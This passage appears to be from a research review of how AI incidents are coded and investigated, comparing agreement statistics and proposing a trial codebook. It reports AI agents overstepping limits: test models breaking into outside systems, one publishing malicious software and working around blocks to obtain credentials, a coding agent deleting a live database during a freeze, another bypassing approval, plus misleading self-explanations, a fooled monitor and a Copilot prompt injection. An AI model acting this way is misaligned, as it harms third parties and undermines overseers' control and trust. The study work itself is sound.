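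Two coders independently coded a random sample of 150 incidents. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. By convention, firm conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.80, and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones. Jiao and colleagues therefore call every finding that depends on failure modes provisional. Agreement was lower, with a kappa of 0.58, on whether to flag a plausible worst case when a report left the harm unconfirmed.

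The coders had the most trouble with two distinctions. The first was between violating the norms of a setting, such as expectations about what is suitable for a child, and failing to comply with rules or regulations. Those two codes account for 625 of the 1,331 incidents, so the uncertainty affects the main results. The second was between improper and malicious use, which depends on what a person intended.

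The rule about the closest failure is also harder to apply than it looks. At a high school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues code this as a reliability failure and mention the lack of human confirmation only as a contributing factor, which they leave out of their counts. But the lack of confirmation came after the detector's error and was arguably closer to the handcuffing, so a coder following Eurostat's rule, which selects the last thing to go wrong, could easily have chosen it.

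The paper describes no failure mode in which a system pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a video app shows a teenager more and more distressing clips because its training rewarded viewing time, much like the robot rewarded for speed. Under this codebook, that would probably be a violation of contextual norms. Jiao and colleagues put Snap's decision to add a chatbot to an app with many young users in the same category, though a regulator would need a different remedy for each of the two cases.

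### Deciding what is an agent

Coders have to decide whether a system was an agent before they can code why it acted. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) found that this decision was the main source of disagreement. They propose that companies govern agents through four layers of control, covering the single agent, groups of agents, human supervision and day-to-day operations. To test the idea, they coded which layer had failed in public incidents.

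The researchers used AI models as coders. When they gave one model two differently worded versions of the instructions, agreement between the two sets of codes was kappa = 0.83. They note that this measures how consistent the coding is when the instructions are reworded, not agreement between independent coders, because the same model coded both times. They then gave the original instructions to a model from another company. The two models disagreed on 32 of 363 candidates, for a kappa of 0.643. Most of those disagreements were about whether a system had acted autonomously over several steps, which determined whether the candidate belonged in the study. Few were about which layer had failed.

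The first author settled the disagreements, and the corpus grew from 50 incidents to 62. Almost a fifth of the final incidents were included because a second model produced a different reading of the same sources. As with the robot counts, any share of agent incidents would depend on who decided what to include.

Human coders agreed more closely on a similar question. Two coders for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* independently screened 50 candidates, with a kappa of 0.85. But their candidates were easier to classify: they came from searches for known agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. The models may have disagreed as much because their cases were harder as because of any weakness in their coding.

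The models agreed much less on secondary codes, which record the other layers that contributed. Of the secondary codes that either model assigned to an incident, both assigned only about 17% on average. This is a serious weakness because Telukunta and colleagues rely on those codes for one of their headline findings, that 82% of the incidents involved more than one layer. The first author reviewed the differences, but one person's decisions don't show that another person would have decided the same way. Codes for secondary source were similarly unreliable in the injury studies.

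The study gives each incident a primary code for the earliest layer that would have interrupted it if that layer had worked properly. This rule put 52 of the 62 incidents in the single-agent layer, including many in which an attacker had planted instructions for the agent to follow. The rule helps someone decide where to add a safeguard, but it doesn't separate causes. The study excludes physical robots, but its rule would give all three warehouse collisions the same primary code, because a second, independent device that kept the robot off the walkway would have prevented each of them.

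### Scoring signs of a goal

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) came closest of these studies to coding goals. It looked for "scheming", which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a shared chat. One language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts, and another scored each of the remaining 183,420 out of nine for evidence of scheming. To score five, a post needed a transcript or screenshot that was more plausibly explained by scheming or related behaviour than by something mundane. After removing duplicates and experiments, the researchers had 698 incidents from the five months to mid-March 2026.

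By comparison, MIT's code for systems pursuing their own goals applied to at most eight of 988 incidents in the AI Incident Database. One reason for the difference is that a transcript can include the user's instructions, the system's replies and the commands it ran, most of which a news story leaves out. Another is that the 698 figure is not a count of autonomy failures. It includes "scheming-related" behaviour, so a system could qualify by openly taking a single action against the user's wishes, or by concealing something without any sign of a misaligned goal.

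Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the model to choose a mundane error whenever it was in doubt. Like the presumption of accident in OIICS, this default helps keep the count from being inflated, in this case by users who mistake ordinary bugs for scheming. A transcript often contains enough evidence to override the default, but a one-sentence report of a robot collision seldom does.

The highest-scoring incident, at eight out of nine, began when an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. A volunteer maintainer rejected the code, and the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not explicitly call for such a post. This helps rule out a bad instruction as the explanation, and someone coding the incident from the blog post alone could not have known it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* codes what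 appears to be the same event as a high-autonomy boundary violation. That coding is also accurate, but it omits the post's apparent purpose, which was to get the code accepted.

To measure agreement, two experts scored 52 posts, and their weighted kappa was 0.70. This probably overstates how well they would agree on ordinary posts, because the researchers picked the 52 to include examples of each behaviour as well as posts with no sign of scheming. This version of kappa also weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap. But a post needs a score of at least five to count as an incident, so a one-point gap can decide whether it is included. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly five, and two experts could have a high weighted kappa and still disagree about whether many of those qualify.

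The best of nine models matched the experts' consensus with a kappa of 0.77, slightly better than the experts matched each other. Since the consensus was usually an average of two scores, it was probably easier to match than either expert's own scores.

### How well the pattern holds

These results suggest that coders can establish who was supervising, and usually who acted, but have more trouble establishing why a system acted. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) complicates the finding about who acted. It compared 9,001 AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to investors. One Claude model coded all the incidents, and a smaller one independently coded a tenth of them. The table compares the two models' agreement with that of coders in the other studies.

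| Study | What coders judged | Agreement | Cases coded twice | Coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | Autonomy band | 0.95 | 139 | People |
| *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* | Each of 12 failure modes | 0.74–0.93 | 139 | People |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Who provided the system | 0.86–0.92 | About 900 | AI models |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Who deployed the system | 0.66–0.84 | About 900 | AI models |
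| Allmendinger and colleagues | Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 | About 900 | AI models |
| Jiao and colleagues | One failure mode | 0.67 (alpha) | 150 | People |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Scheming score | 0.70 (weighted) | 52 | People |
| Telukunta and colleagues | Whether to include a case, and which layer failed | 0.643 | 363 | AI models |

The models agreed less about who had deployed a system than about the type of risk, so "who" questions are not always easier. The answer can depend on how "deployer" is defined. For example, when hackers exploited one of Meta's AI systems, the AI Incident Database listed both the hackers and Meta as deployers. This example and the 113 debatable records in *The Agent Incident Registry* suggest that coders need a precise rule even for naming the actor.

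The samples are also small. If the 139 incidents had about the same mix as the full 695, the 0.74 for drifting behaviour reflects about five disagreements, and the 0.93 for the most reliable mode about two. A few different incidents could have reversed the order of these two modes. A rough calculation gives a plausible range of 0.5 to 0.95 for drift, compared with 0.9 to 1 for the autonomy band. In the study of children, chance could easily produce the gap between 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failure modes in 150 incidents.

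The gap between 0.95 for autonomy and 0.67 for failure modes in the study of children is too large to be chance, but differences in the tasks, reports and coders could explain it. Coding autonomy meant choosing between two bands, while coding failure modes meant choosing one from a long list. A fairer test would have the same people read the same reports and answer yes or no to whether a person was involved at each step and whether the system pursued a goal that conflicted with what people wanted. None of these studies made that comparison. For the second question, the nearest evidence is the 0.70 that Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured on 52 hand-picked posts. MIT's code for systems pursuing their own goals is closer in meaning, but at most eight incidents have it, too few for a reliable test of agreement.

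## What investigations with access to logs can establish

Coders who work from public reports often can't tell why an AI agent acted as it did, because the company that built or ran it usually holds the evidence. Investigators who obtain that evidence can check the agent's or company's explanation against other records. Sometimes they can also rerun the agent from just before the harm to find out what would have changed its behaviour.

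### Which records test which cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* adapts methods for studying human error into a framework with three groups of causes. System factors stay the same from one use of an agent to the next, and include its training data, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors, such as a vague request, a faulty tool or a web page with hidden malicious instructions, are specific to a particular task. Cognitive errors are observable flaws in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding something, making a bad decision or carrying out a good one badly. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person.

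Of these groups, the cognitive error is closest to the harm, and system and contextual factors help explain the error. For the warehouse robot trained for speed, the cognitive error would be the decision to cut across the walkway, and the system factor would be the reward behind it. For the misread worker, the error would be one of understanding, and the system factor would be a gap in the training data. A coder would need to record both the error and the system factor to tell the two cases apart, because "cognitive error" alone describes both. The framework is meant for software agents, so the stuck relay fits less well. The closest match is a tool that doesn't work as intended, which is a contextual factor.

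The table shows which records help to test each group.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| User's request, and outside information such as web pages | No | Yes | No |
| Logs from the code around the model | Yes | No | No |
| Model's written reasoning, replies and actions, with timestamps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System documentation and change logs | Yes | No | No |
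| Tool versions, permissions, states and errors | No | Yes | No |
| Exact settings and access to the model, mainly for reruns | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper uses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to show what public information leaves out. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. The public advisories show that the email was a contextual factor and that Copilot's filters missed it. They don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden instructions for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, which Copilot's written reasoning might have shown.

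Investigators with full access to the records may still be unable to establish the cause of a failure. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o model began to flatter users excessively. OpenAI had all the records, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

### Agreement on conventional causes

Engineers with access to internal records can agree closely on what caused an incident when the possible causes are conventional. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analysed 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs language models for customers. It used four categories: infrastructure failures, such as a bad machine; model configuration failures, such as a missing header; failures of the software that runs the model, such as a timeout;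 and operational failures, such as a badly set alert.

Two people tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it where they disagreed. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. To test reliability, the researchers independently relabelled 31 randomly chosen incidents. The labels matched for about 90% of them, with two or three disagreements. Kappa was 0.89, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.00.

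Coding a system's goals would be much harder than the engineers' task. A timeout or a crash leaves an error code, and the rulebook lists typical examples for each category. The categories concern machinery, settings and procedures, so nobody had to judge why a model had chosen an action. The engineers also had postmortem reports that already described the root causes, so their task resembled the HFACS test in which safety professionals sorted causes that somebody else had identified.

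When an incident had several causes, engineers chose whichever appeared first in the incident summary, which also made agreement easier. The code could therefore depend on the order in which the summary listed the causes. The test also provides little evidence about rare causes. Only six of the 156 incidents were operational failures, so a random sample of 31 would include about one.

### The Uber test vehicle

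On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's logs, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline in fractions of a second.

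The vehicle's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds, the software labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, switching several times. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't calculate that she was walking into the vehicle's path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

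The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms could make the vehicle brake violently for no reason. The human operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave no alert. Avoiding the collision already required harder braking than Uber allowed when the software detected the emergency, and it still did a second later. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The vehicle was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the pedestrian.

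The logs rule out several explanations. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the investigators found no mechanical condition that had contributed to the crash. If the recognition software was built with machine learning, which NTSB mentions only in passing, its wrong labels were competence errors. The rules that discarded the woman's earlier positions and delayed the braking were design errors, because people wrote them. Nothing in the evidence points to an autonomy failure.

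Simulations helped to show which changes would have mattered. Uber reran the crash with software from six months later, which recognised the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Because this braking began well before any emergency, the result suggests that recognition and path prediction mattered more than the delayed braking. Volvo, which made the car, simulated its own automatic braking system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. Assuming ideal sensors, the system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

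The official probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of a personal phone, rather than any of these. Uber's inadequate safety culture was among the contributing factors. The operator had told investigators that the phone was in a purse and that the distraction was the vehicle's tablet. But the tablet had recorded no interaction near the time of the crash, and a video service's records showed that the operator's account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. A coder who entered only the probable cause would record human error and omit what the logs had established about the software.

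### A deleted database and a cloud outage

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* briefly describes two cases from 2025 for which the evidence is much thinner. In July, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database. The agent then reported that it had done this without permission and during a freeze on changes. The founder learned of the deletion only afterwards.

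An investigator could confirm the deletion from a database log and the freeze from the conversation. This would establish that the agent had broken an instruction, but not why. The agent may have lost track of the freeze or mistaken the live database for a test copy, and either would be a competence error. Or it may have put finishing its task ahead of the freeze, which would be an autonomy failure. Its confession doesn't show which explanation is right, because it could have written the same words in every case after rereading the conversation. An investigator could restart the session just before the deletion, repeat the instruction and count how often the agent still deleted the data. If the reminder always prevented the deletion, it would be more likely that the agent had lost track of the freeze.

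In the other case, Amazon's Kiro agent took an AWS cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours while working on a bug. According to the press account the paper summarises, the agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Amazon publicly attributed the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to AI.

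Both accounts could be true, because the permissions explain how the agent could make the change but not why it chose to. A coder who followed Amazon's account would record the incident as a machine fault, since a permission was set wrongly, while one who followed the press might record an autonomy failure. The agent's log could help the coder decide. If the agent was asked for a second approval and looked for a way around the request, that would be evidence of an autonomy failure. If no request appeared because of the engineer's permissions, "bypassed" would overstate what the agent did.

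### Claude outside the test environment

Anthropic has published far more evidence about several incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic judged the first three incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this.

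In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and changed the conclusion. The company found that the models had been reckless in pursuing their task and biased in how they interpreted evidence that their targets were real. It also conceded that the July account had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

Much of the new evidence came from reruns, in which researchers restarted a model from a saved point in the incident, edited what it had just read and recorded what it did next. Reruns are an informal version of the tests for agency that change the effects of a system's actions.

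The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on a public repository. The researchers reran the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, adding signs that the internet was real. With these signs, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. If the model had acted only because it mistakenly believed the target wasn't real, that much doubt should have made it more cautious. When told unambiguously that the system was live on the public internet, the model abandoned its original plan in every rerun, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model therefore gave some weight to real harm, but it needed near-certainty before it would reliably stop.

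Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It acted against the company in about two thirds of reruns, whether or not it was given more evidence that the company was real. A notice forbidding access reduced this rate to 23%, and a direct instruction reduced it to zero. The model's conduct therefore depended on a belief about permission that it had hardly questioned.

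The third model, an internal research system, stopped on its own after recognising a real company. In July, Anthropic had presented this as an encouraging sign. When researchers reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The log of a single run may therefore record an unusual outcome.

The reruns in these experiments began from transcripts that often already contained harmful actions, which may have encouraged more, and another model simulated some of the responses from outside systems. The comparisons between edited versions are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

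The incidents need at least two causal codes. The open connection was a machine fault in the test environment, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened without it. Mythos 5's conduct fits the definition of an autonomy failure, because the model chose harmful actions in pursuit of its task. The investigators found no sign that it had any goal beyond the task Anthropic had assigned, so a code reserved for systems with goals of their own might not apply. A separate incident suggests that this kind of conduct does not require a misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

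Anthropic also looked for a cause in training but found no single one. Before releasing Mythos 5, it dropped some exercises that taught the model to respect boundaries, such as by rewarding it for giving up when a task was impossible. A version later trained with a broader set of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The difference is good evidence that dropping the exercises contributed to the bias, but it doesn't explain where the bias came from.

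### When a model explains itself

A model's explanation can change with the question. Researchers asked Opus 4.7 at various points whether it had permission to access the real company's system, and it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted it permission, it always answered that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note. A coder who quoted one of these replies as the model's reason would be choosing between inconsistent accounts.

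Reasoning that a model writes while it works can also mislead. An automated monitor that Anthropic tested on the Mythos 5 incident flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the written reasoning and left the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. The monitor had treated the model's claims that everything was simulated as true. Software that codes AI incidents from transcripts could make the same mistake.

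Leaving out the reasoning does not always work, because the monitor caught the research model only because of what that model had written about the harm. A sensible codebook would have coders judge the actions first, then read the reasoning and record whether it changed their judgement.

Tools that read a model's internal activity might eventually provide an independent check. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, one such tool detected a signal that the surroundings were real. But the tool can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. It still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

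People give unreliable accounts too, as the Uber operator did, but investigators in that case also had streaming records that didn't depend on the operator's word. The closest equivalent for a model is a rerun, which requires the same model version and a complete log.

### Companies that investigate themselves

A company can have good reason to blame an incident on user error or a bad setting, which suggests a quick fix, rather than on the model's behavior, which would cast doubt on the product wherever it is used. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage may be correct, but it should therefore carry less weight than an outside finding would.

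Anthropic's revision went against that interest, which makes it more credible. But a database editor who coded the incidents in July would have had good reason to record only an operational failure, and would have needed to revisit the record in September. Anthropic may also have an opposing interest, because the September assessment cites the incidents in support of slowing the development of the most advanced AI, a policy that Anthropic favours.

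Outside investigators reduce the problem, but they often depend on the company for data. The NTSB got the driving logs from Uber and compared the vehicle's movements with separate records from Volvo's equipment. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The first agreement runs for eight weeks.

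### The incidents nobody examines

Investigations on this scale are rare. The Uber report took 20 months. Anthropic began looking for its incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had broken out of a test. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed another set of runs that also had internet access, which included a January incident that came to light in August. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

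An incident that surfaced seven months late would often be impossible to reconstruct, because many companies would no longer have the logs. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Anthropic's default in 2025 was to keep business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it had detected a violation of its rules. Some customers have agreements under which the developer normally stores nothing.

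The paper recommends keeping logs longer when agents handle money or can access people's accounts. That would help with individual cases, but investigators would still choose which ones to examine. They are more likely to examine a death, or an event a company has decided to disclose, than a small loss that nobody noticed. The share of autonomy failures among investigated incidents could therefore differ greatly from the share among all incidents.

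## Coding schemes compared on the same incidents

A codebook has to work for both the few incidents that investigators examine closely and the many that nobody examines. A database could record causes in at least four ways: add one category for autonomy failures, use two source fields, have coders record observable facts from which a rule derives the category, or keep a detailed narrative with no causal code.

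### Four ways to record a cause

The simplest change is to add "autonomy failure" to a list that also includes machine fault, competence error, design error, human error and unknown, and have coders choose one. Anyone could then count autonomy failures with a single query, and coders would have only one decision to make. But that decision combines several judgements, including whether the parts worked and whether the system was pursuing a goal. Because coders record only their final choice, nobody can tell which judgement caused two of them to disagree, and if new evidence settles one judgement, someone has to code the incident again from the start.

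A database with two source fields would follow the Australian injury scheme, TOOCS. One field records what did the harm, and the other records where things began to go wrong. Safe Work Australia uses the same list of codes for both, so an AI database could add "learned system" and "software setting" to one list and use them in either field. Coders can often fill in both fields from a short report without judging anyone's goal. The main objection is that an autonomy failure can occur between the two points the fields record. Suppose a wrongly set permission gives an agent access to a database, and the agent then chooses to delete it. The fields would contain "agent" and "permission", as they would if a bug in the agent had deleted the database.

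Under a fact-based scheme, coders record facts such as whether the system crossed a stated limit, and a fixed rule turns their answers into a category. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, used this method to audit 102 safety evaluations of AI agents. A script derived each verdict from the recorded answers, so nobody could adjust a verdict by hand. The verdicts concerned what each evaluation had measured, not why an agent had acted, so the audit is a precedent only for the method. The method's main advantage is that database maintainers can change the rule and recompute every category without rereading the reports.

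This scheme can look more objective than it is, because someone has to choose the rule, and a different rule would give a different count. Coders also have more chances to disagree. If two coders agreed 90% of the time on each of seven fields, and their disagreements were independent across fields, they would agree on all seven in only 48% of incidents ($0.9^7$). They would agree on the derived category more often than that, because many combinations of answers lead to the same category.

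In a narrative-only scheme, editors write a full account of each incident and leave later researchers to determine the cause. Those researchers can search the accounts using any definition they like, so nothing needs recoding when definitions change, and language models have made it practical to reread thousands of narratives. Researchers found robot injuries this way, but they could search for the word "robot", and two NIOSH counts of robot deaths still differed by at least 20. A search also finds only what the writer included. The AI Incident Database's descriptions are about 500 characters long, which leaves little room to explain what instructions a system had, what blocked it and what it did next.

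### A trial codebook

The fact-based codebook below is this reference's own construction. No database uses it, and nobody has tested it.

| Field | Possible answers | How to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Last consequential step | Learned system; machine following fixed rules; person; not known | Find the last act or decision without which the harm would probably not have happened |
| Autonomy level | Low; high; not known | Low if a person took part in each step; high if people only delegated, approved or watched |
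| Fault found | Found; none after a check; not known | Answer separately for the acting system and for its surroundings, such as permissions and network connections. Copy a published finding, and do not infer one from words like "malfunctioned" |
| Prompt for the act | Adversary; instruction; neither; not known | Count an instruction only if it called for the harmful act itself, not just for the task |
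| Stated limit crossed | Yes; no; not known | Count a limit only if someone had given it to the system beforehand |
| Adapted around an obstacle | Yes; no; not known | Yes if something blocked the system or made its route costlier, it found another way to the same outcome, and that other way did the harm |
| Grade of evidence | A, B or C for each answer | A if investigators examined logs or equipment; B if someone directly involved published an account or part of the record; C if there are only press reports |

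The autonomy field has just two levels because *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* found that reports seldom support finer ones.

The fault field separates the acting system from its surroundings because both affect whether an agent acts outside its permitted scope. In Bouke's model, the chance of such an act is the chance that the agent attempts it, multiplied by the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. If an agent attempts such an act on 20% of occasions and half the attempts succeed, the result is 10%. Closing a network connection lowers the success rate, but the agent may make just as many attempts. In 20 of the 22 agent incidents that Bouke examined, the surroundings let the act take effect. A database that ruled out an autonomy failure whenever the surroundings were at fault would therefore miss many of the cases it was meant to record.

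Coders also need a strict rule for what to record when a report doesn't give the answer. A second coder, working blind, answered three of Bouke's questions about the 22 incidents. Kappa was 0.74 for whether several agents had coordinated, 0.62 for whether the agent had stopped safely, and only 0.33 for whether it could have completed its task within its permitted scope. In almost all the disagreements on the last question, one coder inferred a definite answer from the report while the other chose "unknown". Bouke then tightened the rule on stopping so that coders could answer "no" only if the report stated that the agent had carried on. The trial codebook treats missing information the same way.

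The category follows from the answers in six steps:

1. Enter "not known" wherever the sources are silent, or conflict with no stronger evidence to settle the matter.
2. Answer "yes" for machine fault if investigators or the company found a fault in the acting system or its surroundings. Answer "no" if a check of the acting system found none and no source reports one elsewhere. Otherwise answer "undetermined".
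3. Answer "no" for autonomy failure if a person or a fixed-rule machine took the last step, if an adversary or an instruction prompted the act, if a published finding attributes the act itself to a fault in the acting system, or if grade A evidence shows that the system did not adapt around an obstacle.
4. Answer "yes" for autonomy failure if a learned system took the last step, a check found no fault in it, neither an adversary nor an instruction prompted the act, and the system adapted around an obstacle. All of these answers need grade A or B evidence.
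5. In every other case, answer "undetermined" for autonomy failure, and flag the incident for follow-up if the system crossed a stated limit.
6. Combine the two answers. Two "yes" answers give "mixed", and one "yes" with one "no" gives the cause marked "yes". Two "no" answers give "other cause", which includes competence errors, design errors and human error. If either answer is "undetermined", so is the result, but the record keeps the answer that coders could settle.

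The rule does not use autonomy level, because that describes the deployment, but analysts can still compare autonomy level with the results. Crossing a limit is not enough for a "yes", because a system that misinterpreted the limit would also cross it.

The rule will miss some autonomy failures. For example, a warehouse robot that has wrongly learned to keep right may drive down a repainted walkway without meeting an obstacle. If investigators had its logs, step 3 would then rule out an autonomy failure. Requiring adaptation is still reasonable for a first version, because false positives quickly outnumber true cases when a cause is rare.

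### Five incidents under the trial codebook

The table applies the codebook to the driverless forklift, the Uber test vehicle, the Replit and Kiro coding agents, and the Anthropic test in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. Anthropic's four incidents each need their own record because they involved different models that behaved differently.

| Field | Forklift | Uber | Replit | Kiro | Mythos 5 |
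|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last consequential step | Fixed-rule machine | Not known | Learned system | Learned system | Learned system |
| Autonomy level | High | High | High | High | High |
| Fault in acting system | None | None | Not known | Not known | None |
| Fault in surroundings | None reported | None reported | Not known | Found | Found |
| Prompt for the act | Neither | Neither | Neither | Not known | Neither |
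| Stated limit crossed | No | No | Yes | Not known | No |
| Adapted around an obstacle | No | No | Not known | Not known | Yes |
| Grade of evidence | B | A | B | B for the permission, otherwise C | A |
| **Machine fault** | No | No | Undetermined | Yes | Yes |
| **Autonomy failure** | No | No | Undetermined, flagged | Undetermined | Yes |
| **Result** | Other cause | Other cause | Undetermined | Undetermined | Mixed |

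All five incidents have the same autonomy level, so that field could not have separated them. Some of the other answers are debatable. In the Uber case, a coder could choose either the operator's failure to brake or the software's delay in braking as the last consequential step, but both choices result in "other cause".

Under stated limits, Mythos 5 crossed no limit that anyone had given it. According to Anthropic, the prompts said that the models had no internet access, but not which systems were in scope or where the models could look for the secret they had to find. A rule that required a broken instruction would therefore have excluded this incident, the most thoroughly documented autonomy failure of the five.

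The evidence of adaptation is much clearer. The model needed an email address to publish its package, and a phone number to register the address. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free, disposable email provider that the software repository had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database.

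### Where the schemes disagree

The next table shows how coders would probably record the same incidents under all four schemes.

| Incident | One category | Two source fields: what did the harm; where it began | Facts and a rule | Narrative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift | Design error or human error | Forklift; plastic strip or automatic restart | Other cause | The restart, the plastic and the skipped emergency stop |
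| Uber | Human error, if coders follow the official probable cause | Test vehicle; operator's distraction | Other cause | The phone, the wrong labels and the braking delay |
| Replit | Autonomy failure, competence error or unknown | Coding agent; coding agent | Undetermined, flagged | The freeze, the deletion and the agent's confession |
| Kiro | Machine fault or autonomy failure, depending on the account | Kiro; wrongly set permission | Undetermined, with a machine fault established | Both accounts |
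| Mythos 5 | Machine fault in July 2026, autonomy failure in September | Claude Mythos 5; open internet connection | Mixed | Depends on when the editor wrote it |

None of the schemes records the forklift incident as an autonomy failure, even though the machine was running alone and restarted by itself. The two source fields are the most useful here because a safety manager can use them to trace the incident to the plastic wrap or the restart. "Other cause" is correct but doesn't identify either one.

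The same weakness matters more in the Uber case. "Other cause" groups the software's wrong labels, which were probably competence errors, with the operator's phone use. Counting competence errors too would require another question with its own rule. The single category loses even more information if coders enter only the NTSB's probable cause.

Coders limited to a single category are most likely to have to guess on the Replit incident. A coder who believed the agent's confession would choose autonomy failure, and a more cautious one would choose competence error or unknown. *The Agent Incident Registry* codes the agent as semi-autonomous because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each, but within a task that the user had delegated. Bouke records that the agent carried on instead of stopping, and grades the evidence as medium. Neither study settles which category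 is right, and neither coding includes a reason for the deletion. With the trial codebook's flag, a researcher would at least know that the session log is worth requesting.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records the dispute over Kiro in its short narrative but not in its machine-assigned MIT codes. The narrative gives both the press account, in which Kiro deleted and recreated part of a working environment, and Amazon's denial. The codes are "AI", "unintentional" and "lack of capability or robustness". Anyone who counted incidents by those codes would adopt one side of the dispute without knowing there was another.

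Amazon says that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a senior employee told the *Financial Times* about at least two outages in which engineers let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening. Amazon says that the second outage never happened, and that the safeguards it added after the first include mandatory peer review for production access. If peer review was not mandatory before the outage, Kiro may not have bypassed any approval rule, although the press account said it did. The trial codebook therefore records the permission as a fault and the crossed limit as "not known".

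The two source fields for Mythos 5 would have had the same entries in July and September, although Anthropic changed its conclusion about the cause in between. That stability is useful in a statistical series, but it comes from leaving out the model's conduct. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems through an open connection, so its entries would again be the model and the connection. Those entries would omit what Bouke reports, which is that the model had tried to abort the task with a command that failed because of a misconfiguration, and then tried to give up seven more times. The failed command resembles the warehouse robot's stuck relay. Anthropic has not yet investigated this incident in the same depth, so a coder should probably leave autonomy failure undetermined.

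Coders using a single category could count anywhere from zero to three autonomy failures across the five incidents, and readers could not see that uncertainty from the total. The fact-based scheme records one autonomy failure and two undetermined incidents, so the data show a range of one to three. Getting a count from the narratives requires searching them.

### Several causes and one primary code

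Many users of statistics want one cause per incident, so that the shares add up to 100%. This requires a rule for selecting the cause, and reasonable rules can give different answers. Jiao and colleagues chose the failure closest to the harm, which for Mythos 5 would be the model's conduct. The cause would be the open connection under the Australian rule, which starts with the first event.

The NTSB's format avoids some of this loss. Its Uber report gives one probable cause and a list of contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. But investigators who have spent 20 months on a crash can compile such a list much more consistently than coders working from news reports. In the injury studies and in work by Telukunta and colleagues, optional secondary codes were among the least reliable.

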